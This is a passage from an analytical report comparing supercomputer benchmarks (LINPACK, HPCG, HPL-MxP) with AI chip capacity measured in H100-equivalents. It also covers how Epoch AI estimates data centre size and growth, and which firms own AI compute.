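| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.76 | 2.8% | 3.3 | 24.4-fold |

JUPITER has no HPCG result. El Capitan's gain is relative to its older LINPACK score of 1.742 exaflops.

### Why HPCG scores are so low

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), like LINPACK, solves a large system of linear equations, but its system is sparse, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are zero. Such systems arise when a physical model divides space into a grid and each point affects only its neighbours. In HPCG, a point has at most 26 neighbours, so each equation has at most 27 non-zero coefficients. The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess and improves it in steps, each of which multiplies the coefficient table by a list of numbers.

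For every non-zero coefficient, the processor typically fetches an 8-byte value and a 4-byte number giving its column. It then does one multiplication and one addition, and doesn't need that coefficient again until the next pass. So 12 bytes of data provide work for only two operations, and the highest possible speed is roughly

HPCG speed in flop/s = memory speed in bytes per second ÷ 6.

LineShine's 45,360 chips can each read about 4 terabytes per second from their fast memory, or 181 petabytes per second in total. At six bytes per operation, that limits the machine to about 30 petaflops. It scored 22.0 petaflops, which is nearly three-quarters of that limit but 0.8% of its 64-bit peak. The memory was busy for most of the run while most of the arithmetic units were idle, so adding more arithmetic units would hardly have raised the score.

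Fugaku ranks ninth on LINPACK but third on HPCG because its designers put much more of the budget into memory. Each of its chips can read about 1 terabyte of data per second and has a peak speed of 3.4 teraflops, so Fugaku can fetch about 4.5 times as much data per operation at peak speed as LineShine. Aurora is nearly twice as fast as Eni's HPC7 on LINPACK, but HPC7 beats it on HPCG with 5.95 petaflops.

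Most scientific programs perform somewhere between the HPCG and LINPACK benchmarks, so the two are more useful as a pair. Kogge estimated in 2011 that programs typically used 5 to 10% of a machine's peak, well above HPCG's 1% and well below LINPACK's 50 to 80%. ITPro therefore goes a little too far in describing HPCG as a measure of real-world performance.

### How HPL-MxP gets an accurate answer from rough arithmetic

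HPL-MxP requires an answer as accurate as LINPACK's but lets the machine do most of the work with short numbers. It has four steps:

1. Factorise the coefficient table A into the triangular tables L and U in low precision, usually 16-bit.
2. Use L and U to compute a rough solution x.
3. Calculate the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in 64-bit arithmetic.
4. Use the same L and U to find a correction d for which Ad is roughly r, add it to x, and return to step 3 until the answer is accurate enough.

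The equation 3x = 1 shows why this works. Suppose the only available value for one-third is 0.3, so the first answer is x = 0.3. This leaves an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Multiplying the error by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03, so x becomes 0.33. The error is now 0.01, and the next correction makes x 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit, even though the multiplier stays at 0.3. If the rough factors are too inaccurate, the corrections stop shrinking and the process fails. HPL-MxP uses coefficients that avoid this problem.

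The corrections need very little arithmetic. A factorisation takes about (2/3)n³ operations and a round of correction about 4n², so for a problem the size of Frontier's LINPACK run, one round needs less than a millionth as many operations. Nearly all the work can therefore run on the fast low-precision units. The score is essentially LINPACK's operation count divided by the run time, even though few of the operations are 64-bit. The coefficients also remove the need for pivoting, one of LINPACK's slower steps, so part of the gain does not come from lower precision.

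El Capitan leads this ranking, and LineShine is fourth. JUPITER has less than half of LineShine's LINPACK speed but missed fourth place by only 0.0006 exaflops. TOP500 (2026) attributes LineShine's small gain to its lack of accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* attributes the American machines' larger gains to hardware that LineShine doesn't have. The gain depends on how much faster a chip is with short numbers. A chip whose speed doubles each time the numbers halve in length is four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. LineShine and Fugaku, which both lack accelerators, gained 3.6-fold and 4.5-fold. A B200 is rated 56 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit, and CHIE-4 gained 24-fold.

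The choice of precision matters within HPL-MxP too. TOP500 gives scores of both 2.368 and 1.216 exaflops for ABCI 3.0, a Japanese machine with Nvidia H200 chips. Its highlights do not explain the difference, but switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the speed.

HPL-MxP is the closest of the three benchmarks to AI training, which also consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication. But few AI clusters have an HPL-MxP score. Microsoft evidently hasn't submitted one for Eagle, which is missing from the top ten even though a gain over its HPL score as small as LineShine's would have earned it a place.

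### Counting chips instead

Without benchmark scores, analysts estimate an AI site's capacity from its chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expresses the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed).

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips without 8-bit units, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

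NVIDIA's datasheet gives these speeds for the standard server version of the H100. It lists only the sparse figures for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the dense figures are half of those.

| Arithmetic | Dense (teraflops) | Sparse (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general-purpose units | 34 | – |
| 64-bit, matrix units | 67 | – |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 990 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | 3,958 |

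The sparse speeds apply only if two of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. Epoch AI uses dense speeds. Comparing one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed makes the first chip look twice as fast as it should. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, for example, lists 4.5 petaflops of 8-bit speed for the B200 and 10 for its successor, the B300. NVIDIA's comparison gives both chips 5 petaflops dense and 10 sparse.

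NVIDIA has published different 64-bit ratings for the H100's matrix units. Its first description of the chip gave a preliminary figure of 60 teraflops (NVIDIA, 2022). The text of its product page repeats that figure, but the datasheet lists 67 teraflops.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An H100e total is based on rated speed, which chips don't reach in practice. If each B200 counts as 148 cores, CHIE-4's listed core count fits 511 servers with eight B200s each, or 4,088 chips. Each chip would then have averaged about 810 teraflops on HPL-MxP, or 36% of its rated 16-bit speed, even though that benchmark is largely matrix multiplication, which suits these chips well. An H100e total also includes idle chips and chips waiting for data from the network.

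It also leaves out memory speed. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so it must perform about 590 8-bit operations on every byte it reads to reach its rated speed. Training a large model can come reasonably close to that ratio, but writing replies often can't. A language model produces a reply one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A weight stored in 8 bits takes one byte and needs two operations per reply, so the chip would have to work on roughly 300 replies at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. With fewer replies, memory speed limits the chip's performance, as in HPCG.

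H100 equivalents (H100e) also don't count improvements outside 8-bit speed. The B200 and B300 both count as 2.5 H100e, although the B300 has 50% more memory and is 50% faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which many operators now use to run models. The choice between 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers can change a chip's count even more. Nvidia cut the B300's integer speed to 0.319 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware, so it would count as only 0.16 H100e by that measure. A chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but has no 8-bit units counts as half an H100, even if its owner only trains models in 16-bit.

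These problems can distort comparisons between different types of chip by a factor of about two, and sometimes more. H100e is still a reasonable unit for tracking AI capacity over time, because memory speed has so far grown about as fast as arithmetic speed. The B200, for example, has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory speed. Converting H100e into LINPACK performance produces much larger errors.

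### AI chips are losing their 64-bit circuits

The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers is roughly proportional to the square of the number of significant digits in each. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a common 8-bit format has four, so a 64-bit multiplier takes up about 175 times as much space as an 8-bit one. Most AI customers never use 64-bit multipliers, and Nvidia has cut back on them. The table compares four of its chips in order of release, with figures from Nvidia and Tom's Hardware.

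| Chip | 64-bit matrix speed (teraflops) | 8-bit matrix speed, dense (teraflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 624 | 32 |
| H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| B200 | 40 | 5,000 | 125 |
| B300 | 1.39 | 5,000 | 3,600 |

64-bit and 8-bit speed grew together from the A100 to the H100. The B200 has less 64-bit speed than the H100, and the B300 has only a fiftieth of the H100's. Lockwood writes that the B300 has "essentially no FP64 performance" (FP64 is 64-bit floating point) and was designed for running AI models.

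Nvidia appears to be responding to complaints from simulation users. It intends to add some 64-bit capability in future GPU generations, according to HSSL's *NVIDIA reaffirms commitment to FP64 as future GPUs target stronger HPC performance*, but the company doesn't commit to a speed in the remarks HSSL quotes.

The loss of 64-bit speed matters less for programs limited by memory speed. A B300 can read 8 terabytes per second, enough to supply about 1.33 teraflops of HPCG arithmetic, just under its rated 64-bit speed of 1.39 teraflops. So a cluster of B300s might do nearly as well on HPCG as a cluster of B200s, whose memory is equally fast, while scoring almost 30 times lower on LINPACK.

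### Building 64-bit products from 8-bit ones

Software can make up for some of the missing circuits. The Ozaki scheme splits each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. The same method works in decimal, for example to multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on hardware that handles only two digits at a time. The numbers split into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and the four products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. They become 6,720,000, 93,600, 190,400 and 2,652 when shifted to their proper places, and add up to the exact answer, 7,006,652.

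An 8-bit integer leaves seven binary digits for the value after the sign, so 53 digits need eight slices. That makes 64 small products, but the software can drop the ones too small to affect the result, which leaves about 36. Dividing a chip's 8-bit integer speed by 36 gives a rough upper limit on its emulated 64-bit speed:

- An H100 could reach 55 teraflops, less than the 67 of its real 64-bit units, so emulation gains nothing.
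- A B200 could reach 125 teraflops, three times its real 64-bit speed.
- A B300 could reach only about 9 teraflops because Nvidia also cut its integer units.

Mukunoki's 2025 version, which uses 8-bit floating-point units instead, is therefore more promising for the B300. That format has only four significant bits, so each 64-bit value needs about 14 slices and each multiplication about 105 small products. The upper limit would be around 48 teraflops, slightly more than a B200's real 64-bit units provide.

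Actual speeds will be lower, since splitting the numbers and adding up the products also take time. Matrices whose entries differ greatly in size need more slices. But newer variants replace the slices with remainders and need far fewer products, so these limits may rise. Emulation looks like a practical way to run LINPACK-like work on AI chips, but it won't help programs that do little matrix multiplication.

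### Converting Eagle's score into H100s

Eagle allows a direct conversion because it is a large AI cluster with an official LINPACK score. Its listing gives 2,073,600 cores. A server with two 48-core Intel processors and eight H100s, each of which counts as 132 cores, has 1,152. Dividing the total by 1,152 gives exactly 1,800 servers, and so 14,400 H100s. Eagle scored 561.2 petaflops, so each H100 contributed

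561.2 petaflops ÷ 14,400 = 39 teraflops,

or 58% of its rating. Matching the 19.57 exaflops that ServerNews gives for the whole November 2026 list would take

19.57 exaflops ÷ 39 teraflops = about 500,000 H100s.

JUPITER, which has 23,536 Nvidia chips of the same generation, averaged 42 teraflops per chip. Using that figure as a check would lower the estimate to about 460,000. LineShine alone is equivalent to roughly 56,000 H100s on LINPACK.

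The conversion also shows how misleading it can be to compare rated speeds with LINPACK scores. The 8-bit ratings of 500,000 H100s add up to nearly one zettaflop, or 450 times LineShine's LINPACK score, but the same chips would be only about nine times as fast as LineShine on LINPACK.

### Why the conversion fails for other chips

The 500,000 figure applies to H100s, not to H100-equivalents (H100e). The next table shows what different sites rated at 500,000 H100e might score on LINPACK.

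| Chip | Chips needed for 500,000 H100e | LINPACK estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 500,000 | 19.5 exaflops | 39 teraflops per chip on Eagle |
| B200 | 198,000 | 6.6 exaflops | 33 teraflops per chip on CHIE-4 |
| B300 | 198,000 | Below 0.28 exaflops | Rated 64-bit speed |
| TPUv7 | 217,000 | Unknown | No 64-bit rating |

The H100 site would match the combined LINPACK score of the entire TOP500, while the B300 site, with the same capacity for 8-bit AI work, would score less than Fugaku did in 2020. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to compare on LINPACK, because both companies rate their chips for the shorter number formats that AI uses and give no 64-bit speed. For a site that mixes several kinds of chip, the H100e total is almost no help in estimating a LINPACK score.

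### What a real run would need

Even for H100s, 19.57 exaflops is an extrapolation from a cluster one thirty-fifth the size. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 500,000 H100s have 40 petabytes of memory, enough for a problem with about 71 million unknowns. Solving it would take about 3.3 hours.

The network would have to connect all the chips closely. If they form a square grid of about 707 by 707, each chip needs to receive roughly n² ÷ 707 numbers, or 57 terabytes, during the run. The average rate is nearly 5 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of what Eagle's InfiniBand network can deliver to each chip. That looks manageable, but much of the traffic comes in bursts while other processors wait. A site whose buildings have separate networks with narrower links between them could lose a lot of speed, or might have to run the test on one building at a time.

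Failures may be a harder problem. In 2023 Frontier, with 37,632 accelerators, ran for about four hours between failures. At the same rate per accelerator, a system with 500,000 H100s would have a failure about every 18 minutes, and the standard LINPACK software can't continue after losing a processor. The operator could choose a smaller problem. Halving the number of unknowns would shorten the run to about 25 minutes but also lower the measured speed. A few attempts might then be enough to complete a run.

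The operator of a site with Nvidia chips could start from existing LINPACK software and tune it for the larger grid. A site built on TPUs or Trainium would need a new version that emulates 64-bit arithmetic on units not previously used for it, and its score would not qualify for the TOP500.

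## How much AI computing sits in a single facility, and how fast is that growing?

Some AI sites already have the computing capacity of more than 500,000 H100s. In late November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the 8-bit capacity of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Two years earlier, the largest site had the capacity of about 100,000. Researchers estimate these figures from company announcements, building permits and satellite photographs, so the errors are much larger than for a LINPACK score.

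### How researchers found 500 AI supercomputers

Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues built the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* mostly from web searches. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. The language model GPT-4o extracted system names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 websites they found, and the team checked the roughly 2,500 candidates by hand. They also worked out chip counts from the core counts in the TOP500. Two analysts searched for Chinese systems in Chinese.

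To qualify, a system had to contain AI chips, be on one campus and be at least 1% as fast as the fastest AI supercomputer of its time. The team dropped planned systems, likely duplicates and clusters that might be spread over several sites. That left 470 systems, 389 of which opened since 2019. The team calculated the growth rates from only the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

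The team estimated that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies widely by chip and company. The dataset includes at least a fifth of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had produced, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, because Google had little reason to describe machines it built for itself. It covers about 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's.

Missing systems have little effect on the estimated growth rate if researchers miss about the same share every year. The effect is larger if they miss the largest site, as they probably did. In June 2024, the largest system in the dataset was a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had computing capacity equivalent to about 80,000 H100s in August 2024.

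### Growth from Summit to Colossus

The dataset begins with Summit, which also led the TOP500 at the time, and ends with the first Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis. The annual rates in the table come from the team's trend lines for top-ten systems. Speeds are theoretical peaks in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Measure | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio | Trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
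| Speed | 3.46 exaflops | 198 exaflops | 57 | ×2.5 |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2 | ×1.6 |
| Speed per chip | 125 teraflops | 990 teraflops | 7.9 | ×1.6 |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 | ×1.9 |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 23 | ×2.0 |

Growth came about equally from more chips and faster chips. The 16-bit speed of AI chips in general grew by a factor of 1.38 a year. Chips in leading systems improved faster because the owners of those systems usually bought the newest model.

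The power figure for Colossus is an estimate. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 200,000 of them can draw 140 megawatts. The team multiplied this by 2.03 to account for processors, network switches and other hardware, and by 1.10 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives 313 megawatts. They estimated the cost similarly, adding standard allowances for servers and networking to chip prices and subtracting a 15% bulk discount, which gives $35,000 per installed chip. The team expects 90% of such cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

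A 57-fold increase in a little over six years is growth by a factor of 1.9 a year, well below the 2.5 that the paper reports. The rate is lower because it starts from Summit, which was far ahead of most other AI systems in 2019, while the paper's trend line covers all 57 systems that entered the top ten. From Frontier, the largest system in the dataset in June 2022, to Colossus, the record grew by a factor of 2.6 a year.

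The paper compares its growth factor of 2.5 a year for leading AI supercomputers with 1.45 a year for the fastest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023, a rate taken from another study. That rate looks too low for the whole period. From the Fujitsu NWT's 124.5 gigaflops in 1993 to Frontier's 1.194 exaflops in 2023, the leader's speed grew by a factor of 1.71 a year, and growth has been near 1.45 only since about 2012. It is fairer to compare the two records over the same years. Between November 2018 and November 2024, the leading LINPACK score rose 12-fold, from Summit's 143.5 petaflops to El Capitan's 1.742 exaflops, or by a factor of 1.5 a year, while the AI record grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

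AI systems grew faster, but most of the gap opened after June 2023, when Frontier headed both the TOP500 and the AI dataset. By March 2025 Colossus had almost 14 times Frontier's 16-bit speed. The team attributes the faster growth to chips designed for AI and to company budgets, which rose much faster than government ones.

### Estimating a site's capacity from its cooling fans

Web searches work poorly for data centres whose owners announce little, so Epoch AI now relies more on physical evidence. Large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish them from warehouses: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Successive satellite images show when builders add the roofs and cooling units. Permits for the diesel generators often list their number and capacity.

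Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these dimensions, Epoch AI's model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

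The next step is to divide the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment. This gives the IT power, meaning the electrical power available to the computing hardware alone. To get from power to computing capacity, the researchers then have to know or guess the chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has an estimated 636 megawatts of IT power, and its likely chip is the Nvidia B200. In the liquid-cooled servers that large sites use, a B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, and the rest of the hardware adds 74%:

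636 megawatts ÷ (1,200 watts × 1.74) = about 305,000 chips.

Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the site has about 770,000 H100e, in line with the 769,000 that Epoch AI lists. Any error in the power estimate or in the guess about the chips also affects the capacity estimate. The estimates for the two Colossus sites are more reliable because their owner has disclosed chip types and numbers.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In tests, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of independent reference figures, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same figures. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got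 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, so the cooling model doesn't work for them.

Comparing several independent sources narrows the range of estimates for a facility's power. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which houses chips for OpenAI, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, including cooling. The researchers used 147 megawatts as their estimate.

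### Which site was largest in November 2026?

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 followed with 946 and Abilene with 824. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which moved that site into first place. The table gives the later figures.

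| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by capacity because it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, which deliver about a third less 8-bit speed per megawatt than the chips at the other four sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that on 6 November, Epoch AI updated the ranking with New Carlisle on top and also described Colossus 2 in a report as the world's largest AI data centre. The difference in chips explains this discrepancy, because the report compared computing capacity, on which Colossus 2 already led with 1,112,000 H100e.

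Other disagreements come from revisions. In Epoch AI's June analysis, Prometheus set a record of 760,000 H100e in May. An autumn version of the data page, Epoch AI's list of 96 sites, left Prometheus out of the top five, although the fifth-largest site had only 637,000. The late November version listed Prometheus again, at 770,000. The table behind the June analysis also contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", with the same figures as Google's Omaha site. The entry is too small to affect the record, but adding up the whole table would count Omaha twice.

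New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 in early November was 10%, far less than the likely error. If each estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, New Carlisle had about a 60% chance of being the larger site. Colossus 2 led at the end of the month, with about a 70% chance of being larger. The top of the capacity ranking is more certain, because Colossus 2 leads Abilene by 45%.

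These sites are very large by the standards of public supercomputing. Colossus 2 has nearly 30 times as much power available as LineShine drew during its record run (42 megawatts). At Epoch AI's standard figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2's servers and networks would cost about $32 billion, more than fifty times the price of Frontier. But the average site uses only 60–80% of its capacity because of maintenance and idle time.

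### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI published three growth rates in 2026 that seem to describe the same expansion. In June, Ben Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September, Axel Campos and Cottier found that the record for power had doubled every ten months. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that new capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months. The table lists these rates and two related ones.

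| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the largest site | ×3.3 | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | ×2.3 | 10 months |
| New AI capacity sold each quarter | ×2.5 | 9 months |
| All AI capacity sold to date (2025) | ×3.0 | 7.6 months |
| Leading LINPACK score (since 2012) | ×1.41 | 2.0 years |

Capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so 8-bit speed per watt improves by about 43% a year. The older dataset shows 34% a year in 16-bit speed per watt for leading AI systems. Both rates exceed the 26% a year in LINPACK speed per watt between Titan and LineShine, though the AI figures use rated speeds and the LINPACK figure uses measured speeds.

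**New capacity and total capacity.** The nine-month figure describes how many chips companies buy each quarter. The total of all chips sold can grow faster than that for a time. Epoch AI estimated that the world total tripled in 2025 to 20.2 million H100e, which implies that it began the year at about 6.7 million and that buyers added about 13.5 million. If purchases grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add another 34 million and bring the total to 54 million, a 2.7-fold increase. If purchases kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's annual growth would keep slowing towards 2.5-fold.

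Total capacity grew faster than new purchases because quarterly additions surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, growing at an annual rate of roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes that surge.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown slightly faster than total worldwide capacity, but that estimate rests on about ten data points, each uncertain in both size and date. To test the effect of this uncertainty, Cottier varied the figures at random within their likely errors and refitted the trend 1,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting growth rates were 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. All the worldwide rates fall inside that range, so these data can't show whether the single-site record is growing faster than the total.

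Chip deliveries and site openings also happen at different times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install, which may not be in use for several months. A site's capacity jumps when a building full of them opens. The record for computing capacity at a single site changed hands seven times between August 2024 and May 2026, among Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The June analysis predicted that, until the second half of 2027, no site would be much larger than the 1.1 million H100e then planned for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 already exceeds that level by a third. The increase in November alone, 363,000 H100e, was larger than the original Colossus. Extending the seven-month trend to the end of November gives about 1.4 million H100e, so the record is still very close to the trend.

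### How much of the total does one site hold?

The largest AI site has held about 3 to 4% of the world's AI capacity since early 2025. The table compares each record holder's capacity with that of the chips sold up to about three months earlier, to allow time for installation.

| Date | Largest site | Capacity (H100e) | Sold worldwide (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus | 200,000 | 6.7 million | 3.0% |
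| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 20.2 million | 3.4% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | About 42 million | 3.5% |

Prometheus took the record in May 2026 with 760,000 H100e, which was 3.8% of the capacity sold through 2025 and a smaller share once sales from early 2026 are included. The figure of 42 million for November 2026 assumes that sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year through September.

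Epoch AI's coverage estimate allows a rough check. The 99 sites it tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If their chips are as efficient on average as those at the five largest sites, that comes to about 17 million H100e. Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of world capacity on 3 December, which implies a world total of 37 million H100e, of which Colossus 2 has 4%. But the 90% range for coverage is 30% to 79%, so Colossus 2's share could be from about 2.5% to 7%.

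The TOP500 looks much more concentrated. LineShine has 11% of the list's combined speed, and the ten fastest machines have half. The top machine's share has risen and fallen since 2000.

| List | Leading machine | Share of combined speed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | ASCI White | About 6% |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | 16% |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 15% |
| June 2018 | Summit | 10% |
| June 2022 | Frontier | About 24% |
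| November 2025 | El Capitan | 12% |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 11% |

The approximate shares use combined speeds estimated from the list's growth in neighbouring years. A new leader takes a large share when it arrives, but that share shrinks as other machines catch up. Frontier's share was unusually large because it was 2.5 times as fast as the machine it replaced. LineShine was only 22% faster than El Capitan, so its share was modest from the start.

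The ten fastest machines now hold half of the combined speed, up from at most about a third in November 2000. ASCI Red was second then with 2.379 teraflops, and the next eight machines were no faster, so the top ten had at most 26 teraflops. Much of the change had happened by June 2013, when the four fastest machines (Tianhe-2, Titan, Sequoia and the K computer) held 35% of the combined speed, compared with 33% for the four fastest today.

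LineShine's 11% share of the TOP500 total is not comparable to Colossus 2's 3.5% share of the AI total, because the TOP500 covers only 500 machines, while the AI total includes nearly every AI chip sold. Epoch AI's list of 99 AI sites is more like the TOP500. Colossus 2 has 8% of the IT power at those sites, and the top five sites have 28%.

Nvidia had produced between 2.5 and 4.5 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, according to the public estimates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At the 39 teraflops per chip that Microsoft's Eagle achieved on LINPACK, these chips would together reach between 98 and 176 exaflops, or five to nine times the combined score of the TOP500. LineShine therefore probably has no more than about 2% of the world's 64-bit capacity.

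Large sites together still hold a substantial share of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI reported that in late 2025, 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, or around 15%. A year later, the five largest sites together held 4.85 million, about 11% of the estimated total.

### What counts as one facility?

Pilz and colleagues defined a single AI supercomputer as the chips on one campus. They also considered counting the chips in one building, the chips within a fixed distance of a few miles, or any set of chips that can train a large model together. Counting by building would split up clusters whose buildings share a fast network. A definition based on joint training would be closest to what matters for AI, but owners almost never publish the network details needed to apply it.

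In its newer data, Epoch AI defines a site more loosely, as a group of buildings that have the same owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings need not share a network.

The ranking depends on what counts as a single facility. A building at Abilene has about an eighth of the site's power, so a list of single buildings would have a much lower record. Epoch AI counts Colossus and Colossus 2 separately, although both are in Memphis and have the same owner. Together they would have about 1.75 million H100e.

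The size of the biggest site is a poor guide to the size of the biggest training run, because even a fully networked site doesn't have to work as one computer. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and two other companies, and a single site can be used to train several models and answer users' questions at the same time. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs of the time required.

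A training run can also use more than one site. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the weights. The links between sites then limit the speed of training. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, one set of changes is 2 terabytes and takes 16 seconds to cross a link of one terabit per second. Faster links reduce the delay, as does combining the changes less often, but less frequent combining lets the copies drift apart, and the model may learn less from each step.

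Google and OpenAI reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI still considered clusters that span several campuses uncommon and said that developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. That is hard to reconcile with the reports on Gemini 1.0, whose largest version took one of the biggest training runs of its time. The reports don't include each site's share of the training, so they aren't enough to judge how well multi-site training works.

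Companies have a strong reason to improve how they link sites, because a gigawatt of electricity is much harder to obtain in one place than in several. Five linked sites of 250 megawatts would have as much power as Colossus 2, but none would rank near the top of a list of single sites.

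## Which firms own the capacity, and which use it?

SpaceX, which runs Colossus 2, rents part of its Memphis capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its rivals in AI. Deals like this are common, so the companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Five AI developers used about 40% of the capacity running at the time, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, owned almost none of what they used.

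### Five companies own most of it

The five owners are the hyperscalers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Their combined share was 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The analysis stops at the end of 2025 because figures for the next quarter were not yet final.

The table lists the largest owners at the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' capacities come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents (H100e). The shares are fractions of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

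| Owner | Capacity (million H100e) | Share | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | Its own TPUs, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | Nvidia |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% | Nvidia |
| All others | 4.55 | 23% | Mostly Nvidia |

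Google leads because of its TPUs, which make up about three-quarters of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Counting only Nvidia chips, Google would be slightly ahead of Oracle. (Network World pairs Amazon's Trainium chips with AMD's, probably a slip for Nvidia's, since Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon.)

Hyperscalers have a smaller share of total data centre capacity than of AI computing. Network World cites an estimate by Synergy Research Group that they have 48% of the total and will have 67% by 2031.

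### How Epoch AI divides up the chips

The researchers first estimate how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from its revenue and average prices. They then assign all of Google's TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign, because the company doesn't name its biggest customers and sells many chips through server manufacturers.

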